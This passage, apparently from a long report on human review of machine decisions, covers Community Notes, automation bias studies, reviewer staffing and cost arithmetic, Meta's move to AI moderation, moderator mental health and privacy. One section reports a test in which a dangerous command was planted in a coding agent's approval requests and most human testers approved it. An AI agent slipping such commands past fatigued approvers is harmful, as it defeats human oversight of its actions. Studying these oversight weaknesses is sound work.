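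Among languages with more than 1,000 notes, the share rated helpful ranged from 5.8% in Polish to 24.3% in Serbian. A higher rate does not necessarily mean better notes, because X uses versions of the algorithm that make it easier for notes to be displayed in newer and smaller communities. Even so, 42 of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes had no note rated helpful, so readers of misleading posts in those languages saw no notes on them. Many of the 48 had ten notes or fewer, so some would have had none rated helpful even at the average rate, and the software that identified the languages was least reliable for the smallest ones.

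Volunteers also rely on professionals, though how much depends on which sources are counted. Stewart and colleagues found that 3.2% of notes linked to a fact-checking organisation certified by the International Fact-Checking Network, an industry body. Of those notes, 12.7% reached helpful status, compared with 8.1% of the rest. The link may persuade raters, or professionals may tend to check claims that are easier to settle. The 3.2% excludes notes that link only to ordinary journalism, which AI writers rely on heavily. Their most-cited sources include Reuters, the BBC and the Associated Press, along with fact-checkers such as Snopes and PolitiFact.

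Crowd review could reduce the evidence it relies on if it displaces professional fact-checkers. Meta was one of the two largest sources of income for fact-checking organisations in 2024. After it decided to end its partnership with them in the United States, 30% of the organisations expected to reduce their output.

### Community Notes at Meta

Meta replaced that partnership with a programme modelled on X's. Contributors write and rate notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, according to Meta's *Community Notes*. Truong and colleagues say Meta has reported publishing about 6% of these notes.

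The news site Indicator looked at posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram carried a community note, compared with 20.5% on X. Posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election.

Meta replied that its notes appear on twice as many US posts a day as professional fact-checks used to, and that its programme is newer than X's. Both accounts can be true if volunteers correct more posts than fact-checkers did, but different ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the uncorrected posts do, which a count of notes cannot measure. It is also hard for outsiders to find out, because Meta, unlike X, does not publish its data or algorithm.

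## What changes when reviewers see the machine's answer

Reviewers who see the machine's answer before deciding can follow it when it is wrong, which is automation bias, or reject it when it is right, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*. Both errors occur in the message-scanning example, where reviewers wrongly confirm 5% of the harmless messages that the classifier flags and wrongly dismiss 10% of the threats.

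A change that reduces one kind of error can increase the other. Suppose a large red "threat" label above each message led reviewers to confirm 95% of the threats and 10% of the harmless messages. They would find 45 more threats a day but also confirm about 500 more harmless messages. The label would be an improvement if a missed threat were worse than about 11 false alarms, so deferring more to the machine is not always bad.

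### Measuring the two errors

The share of answers that reviewers override doesn't show how often they make either error. Suppose a machine answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. Two reviewers each override 100 answers, but not the same 100.

| | Right answers overridden | Wrong answers overridden | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 20 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 96% |
| Reviewer B | 90 of 900 | 10 of 100 | 82% |

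To count the errors separately, researchers need cases with known answers, and they often include some wrong advice on purpose. In one common design, participants give an answer, see the advice and then can change their answer. Only cases where the advice contradicts the first answer are informative, because someone who already agrees has nothing to follow or reject. Another design compares a group that sees the advice before judging with a group that judges without it.

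The first design may make automation bias look smaller than it is in workplaces, where reviewers usually see the machine's answer straight away. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) discusses an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend and then saw a computer's prediction. Few changed their answers. Agudo and colleagues suggest this may have been partly because people had answered first and knew that the computer was right only 68% of the time.

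People can also overlook something because the machine didn't flag it, which is an error of omission. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) compared domain experts who tagged medical terms with and without automated suggestions. Experts with suggestions found a median of 31% of compound terms, such as "decompensated CHF" (worsening heart failure), while those without found 64%. Correct suggestions cut the median time to choose a label from seven seconds to five. A review screen that highlights threatening phrases might likewise speed up reviewers but make them more likely to miss a threat outside the highlights.

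### Approving a coding agent's commands

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write software and run commands on a computer. If it asks the user to approve each command first, the user becomes a reviewer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how people handle these requests, in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's agent in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

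Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers' success rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Adding the testers to the automated check would have stopped only six more commands.

The fall from 17% to 5% suggests that approving becomes a habit, but tiredness and the rarity of dangerous commands could also contribute. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Unless the organisers chose at random when each tester saw it, testers who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to approve everything.

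The 13.6% is also hard to interpret because each tester had only one command. It could mean that about one tester in seven would nearly always object, or that every tester objects about one time in seven. An employer could address the first problem by choosing reviewers more carefully, but the second would require changing the task.

Anthropic sells the agent and was announcing that the automated check would become the default, so the result suits the company. The testers were not doing their own work, and people protecting their own files might read more carefully. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, and the result would be less impressive if the check also blocked many harmless ones.

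### Overriding the wrong answers

Reviewers can also intervene often without improving the results. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, mostly students, to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each high-school student, such as family background and favourite subject, and a recommended prediction from either a statistical model or another person. One group had to accept the recommendation and the other could change it.

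Participants who could change the recommendation did so 63% of the time, but their predictions were wrong by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for the group that had to accept it. They changed 60% of the worst recommendations, those at least 26 percentiles from the truth, and 64% of the rest. When they changed one of the worst, they moved it by 9.6 percentiles, compared with 11.3 for the rest.

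The loss of accuracy was small, and the task may explain the pattern. Participants had the same nine facts as the model. If a student with an unpromising profile was brilliant at maths, the recommendation would be badly wrong, but nothing on the screen would reveal the mistake. The High Court judges in the Chambers case, by contrast, had facts beyond the wording of the tweet.

Having the final say also made people more confident. On a scale of 0 to 100, participants who could change the recommendations rated their confidence in the predictions at 48, compared with 41 for those who could not, even though the second group was more accurate.

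People sometimes reject advice even when they know it is good. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) tested whether concern about their image makes people ignore an AI system. Participants knew that its advice was 85% accurate, but the answers they substituted were right only about 25% of the time. When they had reason to worry about their image, they followed the advice 4.5 percentage points less often, and accuracy fell by 2.7 points. Replacing 85% accurate advice with 25% accurate answers in 4.5% of cases would produce that loss.

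In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked tables of emissions data that an AI system had already labelled. Those with more negative views of AI changed more correct labels but missed fewer wrong ones, and they were more accurate overall. The system's accuracy on the first three screens made no difference to how annotators treated the next seven tables.

### When a person and a machine beat either alone

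The better the machine is, the more selective its reviewer has to be. For yes-or-no questions, let a be the machine's accuracy, c the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and r the share of its right answers that the reviewer overturns. The accuracy of the pair is then:

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)c

A reviewer and machine together are more accurate than the machine alone only if c ÷ r is greater than a ÷ (1 − a), where a is the machine's accuracy, c is the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and r is the share of its right answers that the reviewer overturns. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overturn a right one. If it is right 99% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely. A reviewer who corrects half of the errors of a 90% accurate machine, but also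 overturns 10% of its right answers, lowers accuracy to 86%. The formula counts all errors equally, so a service that considers missed threats worse than other errors could accept a less selective reviewer.

This makes it less surprising that people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone, which *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) explains was the main result of a review of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024). The pair tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI when the AI was more accurate. Pairs lost accuracy in making decisions but did better at creating content. Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall loss or gain in the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone.

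Expecting a person and a machine together to outperform the better of the two alone is a demanding standard. If the law requires a person to make the decision, the fairer comparison is with that person working alone. A pair can easily do better than the person without doing better than the machine.

Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first answered alone, then questioned an early version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and could revise their answers. They were right 55% of the time alone and 71% with the chatbot's help. The chatbot's own answers were right 75% of the time.

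The chatbot was wrong in 192 of the 768 cases, and participants got 72 of these right, so c was 37.5%. Their overall score implies that they were wrong in about 18% of the cases that the chatbot got right. To beat the chatbot's 75% accuracy, they had to be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, but they were only about twice as likely. The 37.5% also overstates how well they caught errors themselves, because in 20 of the 72 cases the chatbot argued for the right answer during the conversation.

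### Experts at their own work

Most participants in these experiments were not doing their own jobs. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used Mechanical Turk workers, who had no stake in the task, and two gave experts tasks that did not match their normal work. When experts did realistic versions of their own work, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. Expertise may not be the whole explanation, because the studies differed in other ways and experts doing their own work also have more reason to care about the result.

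The best example comes from a child-welfare hotline, where staff use a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A case for humans-in-the-loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score on the screen was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) describe the study in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* The staff presumably learned things about the family that the score did not reflect, whereas participants in the maths experiment had only the information the model had.

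Experts' overrides can reduce unfairness or add to it. Lee and colleagues cite research by Cheng and others on staff screening child-welfare calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between Black and white children in the share of cases sent for investigation, and the staff narrowed it to 9%. But Albright found that Kentucky judges replaced recommended bail conditions with harsher ones more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

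#### Cadets identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received advice said to come from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Kahn and colleagues counted cadets as rejecting correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%.

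The 44.4% probably includes many cadets whose first answer already matched the advice, so they had nothing to reject. This makes it unsafe to conclude from the reported figures that cadets rejected right advice 11 times as often as they followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues describe counting only trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but their total of 516 cadet trials is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44%, or about 519). Cadets had identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice, so they would often have agreed with right advice from the start.

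The difference between cadets and the public is more convincing. In rounds where the AI's advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for factors such as age and practice scores. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the source of the advice had been extensively tested, while the public barely distinguished between tested and untested sources. Military training may explain this, but the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people had more experience of AI.

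#### Admissions officers

Lee and colleagues ran an experiment in the admissions office of a selective American university in 2022. Two models with similar overall accuracy scored 19,545 applicants from 1 to 10 and disagreed on 73% of them. The researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers would see. Showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

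The data are compatible with a true effect of up to about one percentage point. Because only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, an effect of one point would increase an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The researchers could not tell whether officers ignored the score or used it but discounted small differences.

The result is still reassuring, because officers who simply followed the score would have produced a much larger effect. But the university offered the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, not as a recommendation to admit or reject, and officers might give more weight to a direct recommendation. College admissions also have no correct answers to check decisions against, so the experiment could not test whether officers would notice a mistake.

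### Judging before seeing the answer

One remedy is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 people, who judged three criminal cases from witness statements. A fictitious AI system gave the right verdict in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. In the third case, 66.2% of the people who judged first were initially right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the AI's verdict first.

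Most of that advantage disappeared when the judge-first group saw the AI's wrong verdict and could revise their own. Only 43.2% then gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the other group at the same step, and chance could explain the gap. Few people adopted the AI's verdict completely. Participants could rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low, and 67 of the 92 who were wrong at this step chose "medium". Counting only full agreement with the AI would therefore have missed most of its influence.

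In a second experiment, 260 people judged nine cases and rated guilt from 0 to 100. When witnesses pointed to innocence but the AI pointed to guilt, people who had seen the AI's verdict gave an average rating of 28, compared with 18 among those who had not. Seeing the verdict made people less sure of a clear case, but on average they still leaned towards innocence.

People who judge without advice do worse when the machine is right. In the first experiment, 63.2% of the people who saw the AI's verdict first got both of the other cases right, compared with 35.1% of the judge-first group before they saw the verdict. A service that used only the reviewers' first answers would therefore lose much of the benefit of a good machine.

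Agudo and colleagues cite two more favourable results for asking people to judge first. Green and Chen asked people to predict whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Predictions were most accurate when people made their own estimate, saw the algorithm's and then revised. Buçinca and colleagues asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Wrong advice misled people less if they had answered first, but it still misled some.

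A service could also keep the reviewer's first answer, compare it with the machine's, and send the case to a second person if the two differ. This would prevent the first reviewer from abandoning a correct judgement. These experiments did not test this arrangement, which would work only where people and machines usually agree. In the message-scanning example, reviewers dismiss about 9,580 of the 10,890 flags each day, so 88% of them would need a second reader.

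Hiding the machine's answer is also hard when a queue contains only flagged messages, because reviewers know the answer before they open one. The service could mix in unflagged messages, but adding one for each flagged message would double the amount reviewers have to read and reduce the share of threats in the queue from 8% to 4%. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so the lower share could cancel out some of the benefit of hiding the answer.

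### Evidence and explanations

Reviewers might judge more independently if the machine showed them evidence without a verdict. In a similar test by Recchia and colleagues, half of the participants read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. These participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, which was not a significant improvement overall. Reading both sides did help on questions the chatbot got wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. Participants could still ask the chatbot which answer it favoured, so the experiment does not show what would happen if reviewers never saw a verdict.

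In a second study, Recchia and colleagues let people research a chatbot's long answers online. Participants became more confident in the answers afterwards, even when the answers were wrong. One group also had guidance from the same chatbot on how to check its claims, but this gave them no overall advantage.

Studies of explanations have had mixed results. Ziadeh and Knoche compare studies of counterfactual explanations, which give evidence against the machine's recommendation. In some, people felt better informed and spent longer considering the recommendation, while in others the explanations only added mental effort. Model cards, which describe a system's training data and known biases, reduced automation bias in some studies and had no effect in others.

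An explanation is most useful when it reveals a mistake that the reviewer would otherwise miss. If a classifier flags a violent song lyric as a threat, highlighting the violent words will make the flag look more convincing, whereas showing that the message matches a published song would let the reviewer dismiss the flag.

Ziadeh and Knoche point out that people who review text or images can check the original themselves, so they may need less explanation than people who review a prediction based on many numbers. But tired reviewers may look only at the parts the machine highlighted, as the experts tagging medical terms may have done. Ziadeh and Knoche therefore recommend telling reviewers what the system is likely to miss.

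### Fewer but larger decisions

Asking people to make fewer decisions might also help. According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent approve 97% of routine requests to run a command, but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. A plan gives people more to think about, and they may not yet have fallen into the habit of approving.

These figures come from ordinary use, so they don't show that larger decisions make people more careful. Most commands are probably harmless, so even a perfectly attentive user might approve 97% of them. A user may also reject a safe plan as a matter of taste or because it solves the wrong problem. To find out whether people catch more mistakes in plans, researchers would have to plant the same dangerous step in a plan for one group and in a command request for another.

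Approving a plan also can't protect users from a dangerous command that the plan doesn't mention. A service could have people review the plan and run an automated check on each command, sending a command to a person only when the check's result is uncertain.

Threat reviewers could make fewer decisions if the service grouped all the flagged messages from one account into a single case. They would also see more context, as OpenAI's reviewers do. But a reviewer who made a careless decision would get every message in the group wrong.

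## Staff, delay and cost as the number of cases grows

Second readers, audits and appeals all take up reviewers' time. In the message-scanning example, the classifier flags 10,890 messages a day. Reading them at two minutes each takes 363 hours. A reviewer with six productive hours in a shift can read 180 messages, so the service needs 61 reviewers on duty every day. If each works five days a week, the service has to employ 86, before allowing for holidays and illness.

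| Arrangement | Readings a day | Hours | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader per flag | 10,890 | 363 | 61 |
| Two readers, and a third if they disagree | about 22,900 | 763 | 128 |
| Three readers per flag | 32,670 | 1,089 | 182 |
| One reader per flag, looser classifier threshold | 30,920 | 1,031 | 172 |

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), a survey by the tech workers' union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, found a median reported wage of $15 an hour among 160 American data workers. At that rate, with eight-hour shifts, one reader per flag costs $7,320 a day in wages, or about $9 for each confirmed threat. The looser threshold needs 111 more reviewers to find 45 more threats, at about $296 each. Adding a second reader, and a third when the first two disagree, is better value. It costs another $8,040 a day and prevents about 490 errors, or about $16 per error,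 if readers make their mistakes independently.

### When flags arrive faster than people can read them

The 61 reviewers can read 10,980 messages a day, only 90 more than arrive. If one reviewer is off sick, the team reads 180 fewer and falls 90 behind that day. A day with 1,000 extra flags leaves a backlog that takes the full team about 11 days to clear.

If flags rise by 10% and stay there, 11,979 arrive each day and the backlog grows by 999. After 30 days it contains 29,970 messages, about 2,500 of them real threats, and a new message waits nearly three days for a reviewer. Six more reviewers would have prevented this backlog. Even if flags then fell back to their old level, the original team would need 333 days to clear it. Volunteer schemes have delays too. Community Notes takes hours or days to reach a verdict.

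A service that can't hire has three main choices: raise the classifier's threshold, shorten each review or let messages wait. We can compare them by assuming that threats and harmless messages have both risen by 10%, so that 990 of the day's 11,979 flags are real threats. A stricter threshold might flag 88% of threats instead of 90%, and 0.9% of harmless messages instead of 1%, reducing the flags to 10,858. To read all 11,979 instead, reviewers would have to cut their time per message from 120 seconds to 110. For the table, we also assume that hurried reviewers dismiss 12% of threats instead of 10%, and confirm 6% of harmless messages instead of 5%.

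| Response | Threats confirmed | Harmless messages confirmed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire six reviewers | 891 | about 550 | None |
| Raise the threshold | 871 | about 495 | None |
| Shorten each review | 871 | about 660 | None |
| Let messages wait | 891, but late | about 550 | Grows by about two hours a day |

On these assumptions, hurrying the reviewers leads to as many extra missed threats as using the stricter threshold, and to more wrongful accusations. The true effect could be smaller or larger, and a service could measure it with seeded cases. Time pressure lowered accuracy in some of the face-matching studies. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, more than half of the workers with an estimated time for each task said it was often too short for accurate work, though this is their opinion, not a measured error rate.

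Delay can make a correct judgement useless. If someone threatens to do something on Tuesday, a reviewer who reads the message on Thursday is too late to help prevent it. Delay doesn't necessarily make judgements less accurate, and a reviewer who opens a message three days late may know more, because people have had time to reply to it.

Reviewers could read the highest-scoring messages first, so that those least likely to be threats wait longest. But as long as 999 more messages arrive each day than reviewers can read, about 8% will never reach a reviewer. Leaving these messages unread has much the same effect as setting a stricter threshold, except that they stay in the queue as if they were still going to be reviewed.

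Another option is to have a second program clear some of the flags. Meta uses language models to remove posts from the review queue when Meta is sure they break no rule, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. In the example, the stricter threshold drops 1,121 flags, of which 22 are real threats. A second program that cleared the same number would do better than the stricter threshold if fewer than 2% of them were real threats.

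A service can also stop looking for some kinds of violation. In January 2025 Meta began focusing its own searches on illegal and severe material and relying more on users' reports for the rest. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) credits these and related changes with halving enforcement mistakes in the United States, while the prevalence of most kinds of harmful content hardly changed. SMEX, a digital-rights group, objected that Meta had changed its rules at the same time, including those on hate speech. Posts that no longer break a rule don't count towards the prevalence figure, even if they do as much harm as before.

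### Just Walk Out

The cost of review depends heavily on the share of cases that people check, and companies rarely publish that share. Amazon's Just Walk Out system uses cameras and sensors to work out what shoppers take from the shelves, then charges them after they leave. In May 2023 the technology news site The Information reported that, as of mid-2022, Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India labelling images and videos to train the system and checking some transactions. Amazon disputed the number of staff but acknowledged both kinds of work, according to The Information's *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature* (2024).

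According to *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, the same reporting put human reviews at about 700 per 1,000 sales, against a target of 20 to 50. Meeting the target would have cut the review work per sale to between a thirty-fifth and a fourteenth of that level.

The story attracted little attention until April 2024, when Amazon removed the system from its American grocery shops. Articles then claimed that people in India had been watching shoppers on camera, a claim Amazon called "erroneous" (Wooden (2024), in *Amazon denies ‘Just Walk Out’ tech relies on humans watching on CCTV*). Del Rey (2024), in *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech*, asked Dilip Kumar, an Amazon vice president who helped invent the system, about the 700 figure. Kumar said it "sounds high" but agreed that staff had labelled a significant portion of early transactions in the large shops. He said they did so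 afterwards, to train the system.

Kumar said a person may check a visit before Amazon sends the receipt if the system's confidence falls below a threshold. Staff also check a sample of other visits, including some just above the threshold, because the system "can't audit itself". He said people reviewed a "very small percentage" of visits for receipts but declined to give the number.

The two accounts may refer to different things. A figure for all human reviews would include labelling done for training, and one sale could need several reviews. A rate of 700 reviews per 1,000 sales therefore does not necessarily mean that people checked 70% of purchases. Without Amazon's figure for receipts, nobody outside the company can tell how small the "very small percentage" was.

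The labelling also has to continue after the system is set up. An Amazon spokesman told Del Rey that changes to the layout and products of the grocery shops would require significant retraining. Kumar gave other reasons for withdrawing the system from those shops, chiefly that people on a big shopping trip want to see a running total, so the withdrawal doesn't prove that human review cost too much. Amazon has since decided to close its own Go and Fresh shops, but by May 2026 other businesses were using Just Walk Out in more than 360 places, up from about 140 two years earlier. That growth would be hard to sustain if people still had to do 700 reviews per 1,000 sales, although small kiosks may be easier for the system than supermarkets.

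### Meta's move from human moderators to AI

Social networks have far more cases than this. Meta wrongly removed more than 36.5 million items from Facebook in the third quarter of 2025, according to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*. Meta said more than 90% of its removals were correct, so it must have removed more than 365 million items in all, or about four million a day. If a person spent two minutes on each, Facebook alone would need about 22,000 reviewers on duty, not counting the time spent on posts they left up.

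Meta has long used software for much of this work and paid companies such as Accenture to supply human moderators. In March 2026 it said it would rely less on these companies and more on systems built on language models (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). In the announcement, Meta didn't give the number of moderators or say how many would lose their jobs. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reported that language models had already replaced about half of all requests for human moderation. Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year. According to the Financial Times, the change should save Meta billions of dollars a year, but Meta says the reason is quality.

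The case for the change rests on Meta's own tests. Meta (2026) said in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that the new systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and cut the rate of mistakes by more than 60%. They also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Meta later claimed more broadly that the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. This is plausible, since the automated check on a coding agent's commands also outdid human reviewers. But if both measures of mistakes used the same method, the average improvement on content other than sexual solicitation must be below 13%. How far below depends on how common sexual solicitation is, which Meta doesn't report in its announcement.

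*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees gave the Guardian a different account in November 2026. They said that the AI systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and remove posts that break no rule. Some moderation teams had lost half their staff. One employee had tried to report problems to certain teams and found that they no longer existed. Another said that even people who know someone at Meta now struggle to reach anyone who can correct a mistake. Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta* adds that software works much faster than people, so its mistakes can spread much further. Meta rejected claims of political bias in its enforcement and said users could still appeal.

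Meta said in its March announcement that people would keep a key role in appeals against disabled accounts. Four months later, Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported that users could often appeal a wrongful ban only to more AI. Both could be true if people decide only the appeals that software passes on to them, but human review would then not help users whose appeals the software rejects.

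These accounts come from a few anonymous employees, who see the failures that reach them and may be worried about their own jobs. The outside evidence is weak. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's services in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026 (*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026)), about six times as many per month. But the group counts only the cases it learns about, and people may have become more likely to report them.

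Meta's average and its employees' complaints could both be true. Suppose 70% of cases are in languages where the AI makes 25% fewer mistakes than people, and 30% are in languages where it makes 15% more. If people are equally accurate in both groups, the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall, but users in the second group are worse off. Meta says the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, but that figure doesn't show how accurate they are in each language. If the 13% refers to mistakes per decision, an AI that made over 15% more decisions than people did would still make more mistakes in total.

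### What it would take to check the 13% figure

A fair test would use a random sample of posts, including unflagged ones. Human moderators and the AI would judge the same posts under the same rules, without seeing each other's answers. The moderators would need their normal time and training, because comparing the AI with rushed reviewers from understaffed teams would make it look better than it is.

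Someone else must then decide which answers were right. According to The Decoder, the AI learned from past decisions by Meta's human reviewers. It may have learned their mistakes, and reviewers trained on the same rulebook might mark those mistakes as correct. Several outside readers who know the language and local politics would be better judges, and they should record where they disagree.

The results would have to separate wrongful removals from missed violations and report both by language and type of content, which takes a large sample. If people are wrong on 10% of cases, 13% fewer mistakes means an error rate of 8.7%. Researchers would need up to about 8,000 cases for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Testing 20 languages separately could take 160,000 cases. Detecting the difference in a random sample of all posts would take even more, because most posts are plainly harmless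 and both sides would get them right.

Checking the complaint about appeals would also require Meta to publish how many users appealed before and after the change, how long they waited, how many appeals a person read and how many succeeded. The success rate alone could mislead, since it might fall just because software was rejecting good appeals.

### Reviewers' pay and mental health

A company can spend less on review and keep the same number of reviewers by hiring where wages are low. Former moderators in Kenya, who worked on Meta's content through outside firms, say they earned $1.50 an hour, according to Știrile ProTV. At that wage, the 61 reviewers in the example would cost $732 a day instead of $7,320. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey of American data workers, only 23% had health insurance from their employer, and 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately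 trained for. The organisers recruited through social media and workers' networks, which may have attracted people with grievances. The sample also included search raters and AI trainers as well as moderators.

The work can also be distressing. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports on two groups. In the larger one, 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines filled in questionnaires about their health. About two-thirds of them reviewed material showing the physical or sexual abuse of children. On average, they had 13 unwanted memories of their work in the previous two weeks. Forty-three of them, or 25.9%, scored above the threshold for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and almost half scored above the threshold for depression.

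People can score high on a PTSD questionnaire without meeting the criteria for a diagnosis. Trained clinical assessors also interviewed the 19 moderators in the second group who were in the Seattle area. Five of the 19 scored above the PTSD threshold on the questionnaire, but only one met the criteria in the interview. One in 19 is about 5%, but a sample this small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to 26%.

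In the interviews, however, three of the moderators had a current mood disorder, such as depression, compared with none of the 26 people who did technical support or labelled ordinary data. Gauthier and colleagues did not assess anyone before they started the job, so could not tell whether moderation caused the difference. They also collected some of the data during the pandemic.

Spence and DeMarco also found moderate to severe psychological distress in over a third of the moderators they surveyed at one international company. In UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens*, 81% of 206 moderators said their employer should do more for their mental health, though the least satisfied moderators may be more likely to answer a union's survey.

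In the study by Gauthier and colleagues, the number of hours a day that moderators spent on disturbing material did not reliably predict their symptoms. Most spent about four hours or less on it, perhaps because employers already set limits, so the result doesn't show that longer hours are safe. Poor workplace culture was linked to worse depression in both groups, but depression may also make a workplace seem worse.

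Limiting each person's reviewing hours would also affect staffing. If the service in the example let people review flags for only four hours a day, it would need 91 reviewers instead of 61. Its wage bill would rise by half unless it had other work for them during the rest of the shift.

Replacing moderators with software ends their exposure to graphic content, and Meta lists repetitive reviews of such content among the tasks better suited to AI. But the moderators who are replaced lose their income. Those who stay may have a harder job, because if software takes the easy cases, they will spend more of the day on ambiguous and upsetting ones.

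Crowd workers usually have less protection than employees. *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) reports how 23 people who design online tasks warn workers about disturbing material. They had no shared standard, and often learned only afterwards, from indirect signs, that a task had upset people. Many saw a trade-off between warning workers and getting good data. Prolific asks designers whether a task contains disturbing content, but Mechanical Turk offers them less guidance. A service that sends threats to crowd workers for review would therefore have to write its own warning and decide whether to pay workers who stop halfway.

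## What review costs in privacy

Apart from the wages it requires, review takes a little privacy from someone every time a reviewer opens a message. Most of these people have done nothing wrong. In the message-scanning example, 9,990 of the 10,890 messages that reviewers read each day, or 92%, are harmless. Someone who sends ten harmless messages a day could expect strangers to read about 36 of them in a year. But people who quote violent lyrics, or whose dialect the classifier handles badly, would have far more of their messages read.

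If three people read every flagged message, they read harmless messages a total of 29,970 times a day. Calling in the third reader only when the first two disagree cuts this to about 20,900. The looser classifier threshold, with one reader per message, also leads to 29,970 readings, but of three times as many harmless messages. If the main danger is that a reader leaks something, the looser threshold is about as risky as having three people read every message, since each reading is another chance for a leak. If the harm is that a stranger reads the message at all, the looser threshold is worse.

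Finding each extra threat also requires a greater loss of privacy than finding the last. At the current setting, reviewers read about 12 harmless messages for every threat they confirm. At the looser setting, they read another 19,980 harmless messages to confirm 45 more threats, or 444 for each. A daily audit of 10,000 unflagged messages would double the number of harmless messages people read and would find about one threat.

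### Reviews that users did not expect

Some reviewers check safety flags. Many others rate answers or label data to help a company improve its product, and they mostly see material from users whom no machine has flagged.

| Programme | What reviewers do | Does a safety flag select the material? |
|---|---|---|
| Expensify receipts, 2017 | Type out the details | No |
| Voice assistants, 2019 | Transcribe or assess recordings | No |
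| Roomba test images, 2020 | Label objects to train software | No |
| Meta AI chats, 2025 | Assess replies to improve the model | No |
| ChatGPT's Project Lily, 2026 | Rate replies to improve the model | No |
| Copilot images, 2026 | Choose the better of two edits | No |
| ChatGPT safety review | Decide whether a user broke the rules | Yes |
| School monitoring | Decide whether to alert the school | Yes |

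Expensify's app turns photographs of receipts into expense claims. In November 2017 a Mechanical Turk worker revealed that one of her tasks included an Uber receipt with the passenger's full name and the addresses of the journey. Expensify confirmed that it was posting some receipts on Mechanical Turk. Users who thought software read their receipts had no reason to hide where they had been.

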